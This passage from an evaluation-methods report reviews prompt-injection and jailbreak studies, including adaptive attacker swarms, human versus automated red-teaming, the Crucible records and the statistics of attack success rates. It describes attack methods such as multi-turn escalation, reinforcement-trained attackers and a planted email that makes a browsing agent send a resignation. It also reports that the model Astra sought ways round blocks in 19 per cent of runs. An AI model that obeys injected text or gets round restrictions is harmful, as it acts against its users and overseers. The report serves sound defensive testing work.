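The organisers then took 2,679 of the successful attacks and sent them unchanged to all 13 models. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on other weak models 25 to 64 per cent of the time. They worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1 per cent of the time and never worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

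Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a weakness common to many models to get past strong safety training, while simpler attacks also work on weaker models. The pattern is clear, but 44 attacks is a small sample. Participants could also take an attack that had worked on one model and reuse it on another, which may have inflated the transfer rate between models.

For the shop, this means that the origin of a list matters as much as its length. If most of the attacks were found by testing older or weaker models, a strong new model will refuse nearly all of them, even if it has serious faults. The 95 attacks that Gray Swan published are an extreme case, because the organisers selected texts that broke Qwen3 VL and failed on every closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private). A scanner that used only these texts would give all those closed models an almost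 perfect score.

Comparisons between successive models have a similar problem. The full set of 2,679 attacks succeeded 45 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model may well be more robust, but of the two, only the older one was in the competition, so the set includes attacks that people wrote against it and none that they wrote against the newer one.

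CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that security tests have to keep changing, because real attackers look for new methods and adapt them to their targets. A list of attacks on strong models is still useful for checking weaker ones, and the shop could ask a scanner's supplier which models its attack texts have worked against.

### Results on current models

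By autumn 2026, the competition's attacks had almost stopped working on the best models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than 1 per cent of them succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, then tested whether the models had become secure or only resisted those particular attacks.

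They built 100 scenarios in which an attacker injects text to make an agent use a tool unrelated to its task. For example, an agent booking a tutoring session might be made to record someone's blood pressure. Most of the actions are deliberately harmless, so that a model can't pass just by recognising danger. Sixteen attacker agents worked on each scenario in eight teams, sharing notes and their best attempts, with at most 320 tries between them.

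With Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as the attacker, the swarm broke Gemini 4 Argon in 34 per cent of the scenarios. It broke the six other models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and three smaller Gemini models, in 90 to 99 per cent. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models, so these figures are for the models alone. A model might also resist harmful requests better than harmless ones.

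In a smaller test, the researchers left the surrounding defences on and used AgentDojo's scenarios, a weaker attacker and only 25 queries. Their program broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, while an existing open-source attack program broke it in 2. The two tests differ in too many ways to say how much of the drop comes from the defences.

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from injections that a web-browsing agent had encountered, mostly on live websites. They first tried each injection unchanged on seven models, then let a program revise it after every failure, for up to 64 attempts in all.

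| Target | Original text, one attempt | Revised text, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

The percentages are shares of 1,024 tasks. Against some models, attacks succeeded much less often when the attacker wanted the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, than when the attacker wanted a false answer. For GPT-5.5, the revised attacks succeeded on 81 per cent of tasks where the goal was a false answer and 29 per cent of tasks where the goal was a change. For Kimi K2, the figures were 97 and 91 per cent. By analogy, some assistants may be easier to talk into promising a refund than into paying one, but the shop can't assume that its own assistant is one of them.

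### How much of the gain is only repetition?

The two columns from Chen and colleagues differ in the number of attempts as well as in adaptation. Replies vary, so an attacker who sends the same text 64 times will sometimes succeed by luck. If a text works with average probability p, sending it unchanged 64 times can succeed on at most

1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴

of the tasks. The true figure is lower if the text has a better chance on some tasks than on others. For GPT-5.5, this limit is about 27 per cent, far below the 65 per cent that the revised attacks reached. For Claude Sonnet 5, it is about 73 per cent, well above the observed 31, so repetition alone could in principle explain that increase. The limits are rough, since the original texts succeeded on only about five tasks for GPT-5.5 and 21 for Claude Sonnet 5.

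Nasr and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness, because it compares one fixed text with up to 800 tries. Kurakin and colleagues provide cleaner evidence, because they gave different attackers the same budget of 150 queries. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, a swarm running on the weaker Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 24 per cent of scenarios, and one running on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 66 per cent. Both swarms adapted, so the difference comes from how well they adapted. The stronger one moved more quickly to promising approaches and was better at making the unwanted action look like a necessary part of the task.

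They also varied how much the attacker could see. When a swarm running on Gemini 3.8 Flash could read the target's reasoning as well as its actions, its success rate rose from 27 to 39 per cent against Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 0 to 8 per cent against Gemini 4 Argon. The gain was only two points against two older models. This fits the earlier four-choice example, in which feedback helps only to the extent that it is informative.

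### Would a real attacker have this much help?

These testers arguably had advantages that a dishonest customer lacks. When Nasr and colleagues attacked a filter, their search program received the filter's confidence score. Kurakin and colleagues gave partial credit when the model called the right tool with the wrong details. In the Gray Swan competition, participants saw the conversation their text would be added to, and Dziemian and colleagues accept that most attackers would know less.

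Nasr and colleagues reply that security researchers normally assume an attacker who knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power. They wanted to find out whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that a defence can rely on the computing power an attack needs, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption takes more computing power than anyone has, so a defence that falls after a day on a cluster of rented processors doesn't offer comparable protection.

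This is a good answer to a supplier who calls a defence secure, but it is less helpful to a shop that wants to know how likely an attack is. Chen and colleagues collected texts that give some idea of what attackers were putting on websites. When they tried one original text per task, once each, the attacks succeeded on at most 4 per cent of the tasks against any of the seven models. A static test with recent texts of this kind may therefore be a fair guide to the risk from attackers who spread the same text everywhere, but it is little help in judging the risk from someone who concentrates on one shop.

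That person may not need much computing power. In Nasr and colleagues' successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence. A customer could type that many messages in an afternoon, although a person without the program's feedback might need more. An outsider who hides an instruction in an order note has a harder time, because the assistant replies to someone else. But the outsider could practise on another system that uses the same model, since attacks often carry over.

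### Defences that left little to search for

Adapting speeds up the search for a message that works, so it doesn't help if no such message exists. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make an agent commit to a plan before it reads any outside text, because their attacks would necessarily have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. The twelve defences they tested therefore don't represent everything an operator could do. Nasr and colleagues also say that committing to a plan in advance suits only some tasks.

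*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls from outside the model. The standard attack succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time without Progent and 4.2 per cent with it. An attack adapted to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6 per cent of the time. The paper tested only one adapted attack, written by hand, and calls the contrast between Progent and defences inside the model suggestive, not conclusive.

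*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used much longer attacks, in which an adaptive program tried for up to 500 rounds to make models disclose protected information. The strongest defences that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely, so they would have passed a test that stopped after 200 rounds. A filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Because the attacker kept changing its approach, this is much stronger evidence than a clean result from a fixed list of attacks, though it doesn't prove that disguised text could never get past the filter.

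## Do human testers find more than automated ones?

People and programs can both adapt to the assistant's replies, so the value of adapting doesn't tell the shop which of them to use.

Algorithms have for years been clearly better than people at fooling image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker changes the pixels slightly until the label is wrong, and Nasr and colleagues recall that simple algorithms that need little computation do this far better than any person could. Text can't be changed in such small steps, and a minor change in wording can shift a language model's reply unpredictably. These algorithms are therefore unreliable against language models, and Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that expert humans routinely outperformed the existing automated attacks. Some experiments support that view, but others seem to contradict it.

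### Experienced testers against six programs

Li, Han and colleagues (2024) compared experienced human testers with six attack programs in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Both tried to get answers to 240 harmful requests from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, under four defences. RR and LAT change how the model processes harmful content internally, and DERTA trains it to break off a harmful answer it has already begun. CYGNET, a closed product from Gray Swan, detects harmful content and can end the conversation.

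Most of the testers had worked on at least three leading models before their release. Each had 30 minutes per request and used an ordinary chat window. If the first tester succeeded only partly, a second started afresh, and a third tried if a reviewer rejected the result. GPT-4o then checked the conversations the reviewers accepted and rejected about 6 to 12 per cent of them, depending on the defence.

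| Defence | Human testers | Best single program | All six programs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The figures are shares of the 240 requests, and the last column counts a request if any program succeeded on it. The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers' own paper and cover only some of the programs.

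CYGNET appeared stronger than RR against automated attacks but weaker against human testers. Li and colleagues warn against comparing CYGNET's human and automated figures directly, because its developers may have used a different system prompt. Comparing RR with LAT is fairer, since the same programs attacked both in the same set-up. The programs succeeded on 20 requests against RR and 24 against LAT, so a buyer who saw only those results would have thought the two about equally strong. Human testers, however, succeeded on 124 requests against RR and 181 against LAT.

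The human testers could hold a conversation, which gave them a large advantage. Some of the automated programs revised their attack after a refusal, but every attack had to work in a single message. Of the successful human attacks, 91.6 per cent took more than one message. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, a program that escalates its requests over several turns, because its code was not yet public. Their experiment therefore varies both the kind of tester and the length of the attack, and they caution against reading it as a declaration that human testing is superior.

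The programs had advantages too. Two of the six could read the model's weights, which no tester could see. In the combined column, the programs also get credit for six methods per request, while most requests probably needed only one or two people.

The testers' comments suggest how they succeeded. Those working on RR noticed that certain words turned the replies into gibberish and that the conversation rarely recovered, so they learned to avoid those words. One tester's favourite tactic against CYGNET hardly worked on LAT, so the tester had to find another. These are the testers' own explanations, and nobody tested them separately. The human testing was also partly automated, because one tester had another language model write material to use against CYGNET.

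In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to lose hazardous knowledge of biology. Human testers recovered answers to 11 more of the 43 questions than all six automated programs combined. The testers spent 240 hours in total, more than five hours per question, so persistence may explain much of the difference.

### A crowd against one search program

The competition in Nasr and colleagues' study allows a closer comparison, because people and the search program attacked the same systems in 29 scenarios, each a combination of task, model and defence. At least one human participant succeeded in every scenario. The search program succeeded in 20 (69 per cent), using up to 800 queries in each.

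Participants didn't know that a defence might be in place, and the organisers hid the models' names from them. But participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. The search program had more information than the participants about some defences, because it had access to the filters' confidence scores.

The 100 per cent describes the participants as a group. Usually fewer than 500 people tried any one scenario, but a crowd of that size can do well even if its members do badly. Suppose 400 people each have an independent 2 per cent chance of breaking a scenario. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

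1 − 0.98⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9997.

The program, by contrast, had only one run per scenario. If one run has a 30 per cent chance of breaking a hard scenario, the chance that at least one of ten independent runs breaks it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs and expect restarts would help the program considerably.

They also compared the program with individuals. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in about 75 per cent, roughly two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. The participants didn't put the same effort into every scenario, and three people are too few to show how a typical expert would do. The result does show that a company hiring one tester can't expect that person to match the results of the whole crowd.

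### The Crucible records

The largest body of evidence for automation comes from Crucible, a public website of security puzzles. In many of them, users try to get a language model to reveal a secret. Dreadnode, which sells automated testing software, runs the site and supplies example code for users who would rather write a script than type into a chat window.

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of these challenges. The attempts were made between February 2024 and March 2025, so the models are old. Two per cent of the attempts worked, and 41 per cent of the users solved none of the challenges.

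The unit in the main results is the user-challenge pair, which is everything one user did on one challenge. A pair counts as solved if the user ever succeeded.

| Approach | Pairs solved |
|---|---|
| By hand only | 47.6% |
| Any automation (347 pairs) | 69.5% |
| Automation only (160 pairs) | 76.9% |
| Both in turn (187 pairs) | 63.1% |

The last two rows break down the second row. Users with some automation also had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges when each was compared separately, so the gap isn't simply due to their choosing easier challenges.

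Mulla and colleagues recommend a hybrid approach, in which people come up with promising ideas and scripts try many variations on them. The hybrid pairs did worse than the purely automated ones, but users may have turned to a script only after failing by hand, which would give the hybrid group more than its share of difficult cases. The data therefore don't show whether the combination helped those users.

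People were often faster when they succeeded. The median solution took 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. Mulla and colleagues describe the manual work as 5.2 times faster, although the medians differ by a factor of nearly eight. They also note that the comparison is biased, because people rarely write a script for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes.

The solving times are also hard to interpret, because the clock started at a user's first attempt and kept running through any breaks until the solution. On one challenge, the median was 3.9 minutes by hand and 25.8 minutes with automation, but the average was 321 hours by hand and 36 minutes with automation. A few people who came back weeks later could account for the 321-hour average. The medians are therefore a better measure of how quickly people work, at least on the challenges they solved.

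Mulla and colleagues illustrate the contrast between automated and human testing with two sessions. In one, a script needed 614 attempts to make a model disclose a hidden database table, and the model disclosed the contents in the same reply in which it refused the request. In the other, a person got a model to reveal its secret in 12 attempts by presenting the request as a game. Both sessions were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often either result happened.

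### Why the two results can both be true

Nasr and colleagues count a scenario as broken if anyone in the crowd broke it, while Mulla and colleagues count every user who failed. Under the first rule, the gap of 22 percentage points between manual and automated users in the Crucible records almost disappears, because people working by hand solved at least 28 of the 30 challenges and users with automation solved 29.

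The Crucible comparison also depends on who automated. Crucible let users choose, and those who can write a script may know more about security in the first place. Skill alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose experienced users solve 80 per cent of challenges and beginners 45 per cent, whichever method they use. If experienced users account for 70 per cent of the automated pairs and 7.4 per cent of the manual ones, the success rates are

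automated: 0.70 × 80 + 0.30 × 45 = 69.5 per cent

manual: 0.074 × 80 + 0.926 × 45 = 47.6 per cent.

These rates match the reported ones exactly, even though automation makes no difference in the example. The shares of experienced users are invented, and the real records may differ considerably. But the study doesn't separate skill from method, so it can't rule this explanation out.

The effect of persistence is just as hard to separate from that of automation. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. Scripts make it easier to keep trying, which is a real benefit of automation, but people who write them are probably also more motivated than casual visitors.

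The labels partly measure volume. Crucible didn't record who used a script, so Mulla and colleagues inferred it. They labelled a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 messages, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer messages. A trained classifier and two language models helped sort the less obvious cases. The language models disagreed a good deal, with Claude 3.7 finding 580 automated sessions and GPT-4o finding 881.

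Under these rules, a visitor who stopped after three messages counts as manual, which lowers the manual success rate if they gave up and raises it if they succeeded. Mulla and colleagues think they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated, but it isn't clear whether these errors make manual testing look better or worse in the final comparison.

Researchers on both sides have a commercial interest in their results. Li and colleagues mostly work for Scale AI, whose staff carry out commercial tests by hand, and their study favours human testers. Mulla and colleagues work for Dreadnode, and their study favours automation. This is no reason to reject either set of numbers, but neither company had much incentive to look for a study design in which its own product would do worse.

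### How one language model tests another

The few Crucible users who automated their attempts often used scripts that tried variations of the same approach. Newer automated testers use a language model as the attacker, which can choose a different approach based on the reply it gets.

The usual loop consists of an attacker model, a target and a judge. To test the shop's assistant, the tester gives the attacker model a goal, such as getting a 180-dollar refund, and usually some information about the shop. The attacker writes a message, the assistant replies, and the judge scores how close the reply came to the goal. The attacker then uses the message, the reply and the score to write its next attempt.

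Attack programs organise these attempts differently. PAIR repeatedly refines one message. TAP branches into several versions at once and drops the weaker ones. Crescendo stays in one conversation and moves gradually from harmless requests towards the forbidden one. All three existed by 2024, but Li and colleagues' comparison included only PAIR.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) indicates roughly how much the feedback loop helps. Its attacker succeeded about 37 per cent of the time on the first round, over 85 per cent within three rounds and nearly always after ten. Some of that rise comes simply from having more attempts. Three independent attempts at 37 per cent would succeed at least once in at most 75 per cent of cases (1 − 0.63³). The reported figure is at least ten points higher, probably because of the feedback. However, ten attempts without feedback could reach 99 per cent,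 so the result after ten rounds is only weak evidence that feedback helps.

In a loop of this kind, the attacker model may keep notes, but its weights stay the same. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that approaches that scored well become more likely.

Nasr and colleagues used a version called GRPO, which compares several sessions aimed at the same goal. If session i gets the score rᵢ, its advantage is usually

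Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s,

where r̄ is the average score of the group and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. Training makes the messages from sessions with a positive advantage more likely and those from sessions with a negative one less likely. Suppose four attempts on the shop's assistant score 2, 2, 2 and 6. The average is 3, so the attacker learns to write more like it did in the fourth. If all four score 2, every difference from the average is zero and the attacker learns nothing from them.

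This matches what happened with Data Sentinel, one of the twelve defences. At first, the target refused everything, and the scores were uniformly low. Midway through training, the attacker happened on a few messages that partly worked, then improved quickly. Against other defences, the scores rose more steadily.

An attacker trained this way can accumulate experience, as a human tester does, but it needs many attempts to do so.

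### Language models on the Crucible challenges

Dreadnode has also tested language models on Crucible without human help. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) gave them 70 challenges with the same instructions and starter code that human users receive. The models wrote Python programs to attack the targets and could take up to 100 steps per run. Each model had ten runs per challenge, except GPT-4.5, which OpenAI withdrew during the study and which averaged about five.

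Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the models, solved 43 challenges (61 per cent) in at least one run, while 46.9 per cent of the individual runs succeeded. Restarts therefore help a program in the same way that extra people help a crowd, which makes the search program's single run in the 29 scenarios seem more likely to have been a disadvantage.

Dawson and colleagues also report that models were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human security researchers on hard challenges, taking minutes where people took hours or days. Such a ratio depends heavily on how human time is measured. Counting nights and weekends, as Mulla and colleagues did in their analysis of the same website, can make people look far slower than they are. The figure also doesn't cover the challenges that the models failed to solve.

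All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the success rates are out of date. Many of the challenges involved something other than conversation, such as fooling an image classifier. For prompt injection, the category closest to the shop's problem, the leading models had an average success rate of 49 per cent.

### Dreadnode's testing agent

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that runs the attack programs for the tester. The tester types in ordinary language what they want to test. The agent then chooses from more than 45 kinds of attack, writes the code to run them, and produces a report. It can also apply over 450 transforms, which rewrite a request, for example by translating or encoding it.

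Researchers at Dreadnode tried the agent on Llama 4 Scout, an open model that Meta released in April 2025. They gave it 68 goals involving harmful or biased content. In about three hours, it ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 individual attempts, without anyone writing code. The reported success rate was 85 per cent.

This rate is hard to reconcile with the paper's table of outcomes, which lists 401 of the 674 attacks as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals. Full jailbreaks therefore make up 59.5 per cent of the attacks, and adding the partial successes raises the share to only 62.5 per cent.

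The 85 per cent matches the agent's count of "findings", which is 573 out of 674. A finding here is any result that the judge scored at 0.3 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The table lists 152 findings as "low" severity. Removing them leaves 421, exactly the number of full and partial jailbreaks, so the headline rate appears to include 152 attacks that the same table classes as refusals.

The rates for individual methods are also hard to reconcile with the 85 per cent average. Crescendo and another program, Graph of Attacks with Pruning, reached 100 per cent, and TAP reached 96. Any average of those three rates would be at least 96 per cent, so they must use a different unit, perhaps the share of goals that each program achieved at least once.

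The judge's labels may also be unreliable, because one model, Kimi K2, served as both attacker and judge. A message that misled it in one role might also mislead it in the other. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that judge models can make mistakes, and their software lets people correct the labels. They don't report how many labels a person checked in this test.

The experiment shows that one person can start hundreds of varied attacks in an afternoon, but not how many a skilled tester would have found in the same three hours. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally compared the agent with experts, even on how well it chooses its attacks. They add that a full assessment would take days, which they still consider much quicker than the weeks manual set-up can take.

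Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* notes that success against a mid-sized open model from 2025 is weak evidence about the strongest current systems. It also reports that the model directing the tests sometimes refuses to prepare legitimate attacks because the tester's goal appears harmful. Dheekonda told the publication that the team chose a Kimi model for this reason. Nasr and colleagues avoided the problem by training their attacker from a model with no safety training.

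### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

OpenAI uses an automated attacker to test ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for its user. Any page or email the agent opens could contain an indirect prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) presents automated testing as a way to find such attacks before criminals use them.

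According to CyberScoop, OpenAI built the attacker from language models and trained it with reinforcement learning. ITPro reports that OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the company's best attacker, concentrating on the attacks that still succeed.

eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes one of the company's demonstrations. The attacker planted an email in a user's inbox, and the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply. The agent read the planted email while going through the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI also said that its attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps.

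A human tester could try the same kind of attack, but would need a lot of patience to check how each change of wording affects a hundred-step task. OpenAI says that its process finds weaknesses faster than human testing alone, which is plausible, but OpenAI is judging its own system. As a single success, the resignation email shows that the attack was possible, but not whether people would have found it sooner, later or not at all.

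OpenAI said that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, was unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025).

### Which human advantages have evidence behind them?

Human testers cover more than automated ones when many people work on the same systems. The results from the 29 scenarios show this, although the program had only one run in each. Li and colleagues found that experienced testers who could hold a conversation did much better than programs limited to one message. That advantage may well be smaller compared with programs such as Crescendo, which can also hold a conversation.

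The evidence that people invent more new strategies is much weaker. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among their search program's attacks, only ones that researchers or internet users already knew. They call this an impression "at a glance", and they don't report the same check for the human attacks. People might also have relied on familiar strategies and used them better. Li and colleagues' testers described tactics they had worked out for a particular defence, but nobody counted how many were new.

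*RedAgent* (2024) reports that an automated attacker built from language models found 290 new jailbreaks. A new jailbreak can still follow an old strategy, so this number doesn't settle the question either. For a fair comparison, someone would have to sort the human and automated attacks by strategy without knowing which were which.

Mulla and colleagues provide some measurement of how well testers fit an attack to its context. They write that people did better on challenges that required reasoning about complicated details of the situation. Their table has five challenges on which the manual success rate was higher. But those five include only about 40 of the automated pairs, and two of them had fewer than five each, so a few different outcomes could reverse some of these results.

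Programs can also fit attacks to their context. *RedAgent*, designed to do this, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with fewer than five queries on average. The airline attack by Nakash and colleagues also started from context, in this case the company's written policy. Such programs use whatever description the tester gives them. An experienced shop worker might also know that colleagues often approve refunds by telephone, and think of an attack that no document suggests. This is a reasonable argument for involving people who know the business, but none of these studies measured the effect of doing so.

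Several other advantages of human testers are only asserted. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still outperform his company's agent at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends heavily on context, new combinations of exploits, and kinds of system that few people have attacked. He has reason to know the agent's weaknesses, and admitting them doesn't help him sell it, but this is still one expert's opinion. His view of long tasks also seems to conflict with OpenAI's description of an attacker that manages hundreds of steps. The two companies were describing different programs, and neither published a comparison with people on the same task.

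Automated attackers have also improved since the main comparisons. In Kurakin and colleagues' swarm experiment, a newer attacker model did far better than an older one with the same number of queries. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison of human experts and current attacker models on targets from 2026, so the 29 scenarios from 2025 are still the closest available.

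## How should the results be measured and compared?

On Crucible, 2 per cent of attempts worked, yet people working by hand solved nearly half of the challenges they tried. Either figure alone would give a very different impression of how hard the challenges are. The shop has to know what a figure measures before using it to judge its assistant or compare two test reports.

### Estimating a rate

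A version check on the shop's server gives the same answer until someone changes the software, but the assistant may refuse a refund once and pay it the next time. A particular transcript may therefore never recur, though a second tester who uses the same settings can still estimate the same success rate.

In the invented finding from the shop's report, the assistant paid in 6 of 20 conversations, or 30 per cent. Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from roughly 15 to 52 per cent. The method used to calculate such an interval captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 such experiments. If a second tester gets 9 out of 20, the two results are compatible. With 60 successes in 200 conversations, the interval would narrow to between 24 and 37 per cent.

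An attack's success rate applies only to the attack, judge and settings that the tester recorded. If a repeat under the same stated settings gives a much different rate, such as 1 success in 200 conversations, either something has changed or one of the reports left out a setting that matters.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can try again for free doesn't need a high success rate. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

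1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is 1 per cent and k is 100, the chance is 63 per cent.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Attempts within one conversation aren't independent, because the assistant's earlier refusals stay in the text it receives. Attempts in separate conversations are closer to independent. The shop can limit k, the number of attempts, for example by sending customers to a member of staff after five failed requests for a large refund. A 1 per cent success rate per attempt would then give each customer about a 5 per cent chance of getting the refund.

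A report that omits the number of attempts can make a system look much weaker or stronger than it is. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* describes an early test by the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Four models gave harmful responses in 90 to 100 per cent of cases when the researchers ran the same attack patterns five times in a row. If one harmful response in five attempts counted as a success, a success rate of 37 per cent per attempt would be enough to produce the 90 per cent figure.

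Two figures for a much newer model show the same difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of queries in OpenAI's automated tests of indirect prompt injection. In a test by Gray Swan, using 1,810 attacks from its competitions, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5 per cent. A failure rate of 0.21 per cent per query would grow to at most about 3 per cent over 15 independent attempts. The number of attempts therefore explains only part of the gap, and the rest must come from other differences between the tests, such as the attacks.

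### CAISI's 25 repetitions

CAISI measured the effect of repetition in its hijacking experiments on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It picked five things an attacker might want the agent to do:

- send a harmless email to an untrusted address
- download and run a malicious program
- send a two-factor login code to an untrusted address
- send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is meeting that day
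- email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and send a ransom demand.

NIST reports that the attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average with one attempt each, and 80 per cent after 25 attempts each. The rates are out of date, but the increase still shows how much repeated attempts can raise the success rate.

If every attempt had had a 57 per cent chance of success, the chance of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion, and the average success rate after 25 attempts would have risen to nearly 100 per cent. Some attacks must therefore have had a far smaller chance of success than others.

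Suppose the five success rates were 95, 90, 80, 20 and 0 per cent. Their average is 57 per cent. Over 25 attempts, the first four attacks become almost certain to succeed and the last still never succeeds, so the average rises to 80 per cent. The real rates may have been different, but five equal rates could not have produced both averages.

The average also mixes goals that do very different amounts of harm. NIST points out that running a malicious program often succeeded and was serious. Stealing the files worked less often but would do far more damage than a harmless email. The shop would have the same problem if it averaged a 60 per cent success rate for getting free gift wrapping with a 4 per cent rate for getting a 180-dollar refund. The average of 32 per cent describes neither goal, so the shop should report each one separately.

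### What a clean result means

If a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true success rate is about 1 per cent. At a true rate of 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no successes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. After n attempts without a success, the bound is roughly 3/n, so after only 20 attempts it is about 15 per cent.

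After 300 attempts without a success, the tester still can't rule out a success rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, someone making 100 attempts of the same kind would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, which can cost the shop money.

The bound also depends on how the tester chose the attempts. It applies to a large collection of prompts if the tester drew 300 at random from it and sent each one once, but only to a single prompt if the tester sent that prompt 300 times. By default, garak sends each prompt ten times, so 300 replies may come from only 30 prompts. If each prompt either always works or never does, the repeats add no information, and the upper bound on the share of working prompts in the collection is about 10 per cent.

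The bound weakens further if the judge misses violations. If it catches only 60 per cent of them, 300 replies with no reported violation give an upper bound of about 1.7 per cent on the violation rate.

These bounds don't apply to an attacker who adapts, because such an attacker doesn't draw messages at random from the tester's collection. Nasr and colleagues got past several defences that had perfect results on static tests. A clean result from an adaptive tester is better evidence, but only about attackers who use similar methods and make a similar number of attempts.

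Even closely related tests can give different results. OpenAI tested how Astra behaves when something blocks its task, with no attacker involved. Astra never tried to get round a veto from a second model, but it looked for a way round in 19 per cent of runs where the obstacle was an access error or a content restriction. Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that Astra always respects restrictions. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in these tests doesn't establish how the model will behave in other settings.

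### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that success rates of 65 per cent for one attack and 40 per cent for another don't by themselves show that the first attack is better. They compare this to a medical trial in which 65 per cent of patients on a new drug are alive after two years and 40 per cent of those on the old drug are alive after three. These figures don't show that the new drug works better, because they cover different periods. Including more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would be no fairer.

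Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft Research treat a measured attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. Testers have to define that probability by specifying what counts as a success, which goals attackers pursue and how often, and the conditions they work under, including how many attempts they get. Two measured rates can be compared if the underlying probabilities are comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and if each measurement captures the probability it is supposed to estimate, which they call measurement validity.

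Their main example of a comparison that fails the first condition is a 2023 study of two attacks on Llama 2 13B chat. Generation Exploitation, which tries many sampling settings, had a success rate of 89 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request. For Generation Exploitation, the researchers generated eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request, and a scoring model picked the one most likely to count as a success. For GCG, they spent 500 steps improving the string and then generated a single reply.

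A request with a 1 per cent chance of success per reply has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies. Comparing 392 tries of one attack with fewer tries of GCG therefore can't show which attack is more effective. A fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 tries, using strings from different steps of its search.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much the sampling settings mattered. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models and generated 49 replies to each request under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed at around 20 per cent under nearly all of the settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 replies rose with the temperature, a setting that makes less probable tokens more likely to appear when it is raised.

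A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed but raised others from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average for a single reply. But over 49 replies, a request with a small chance on each reply is much more likely to succeed at least once than a request with almost no chance.

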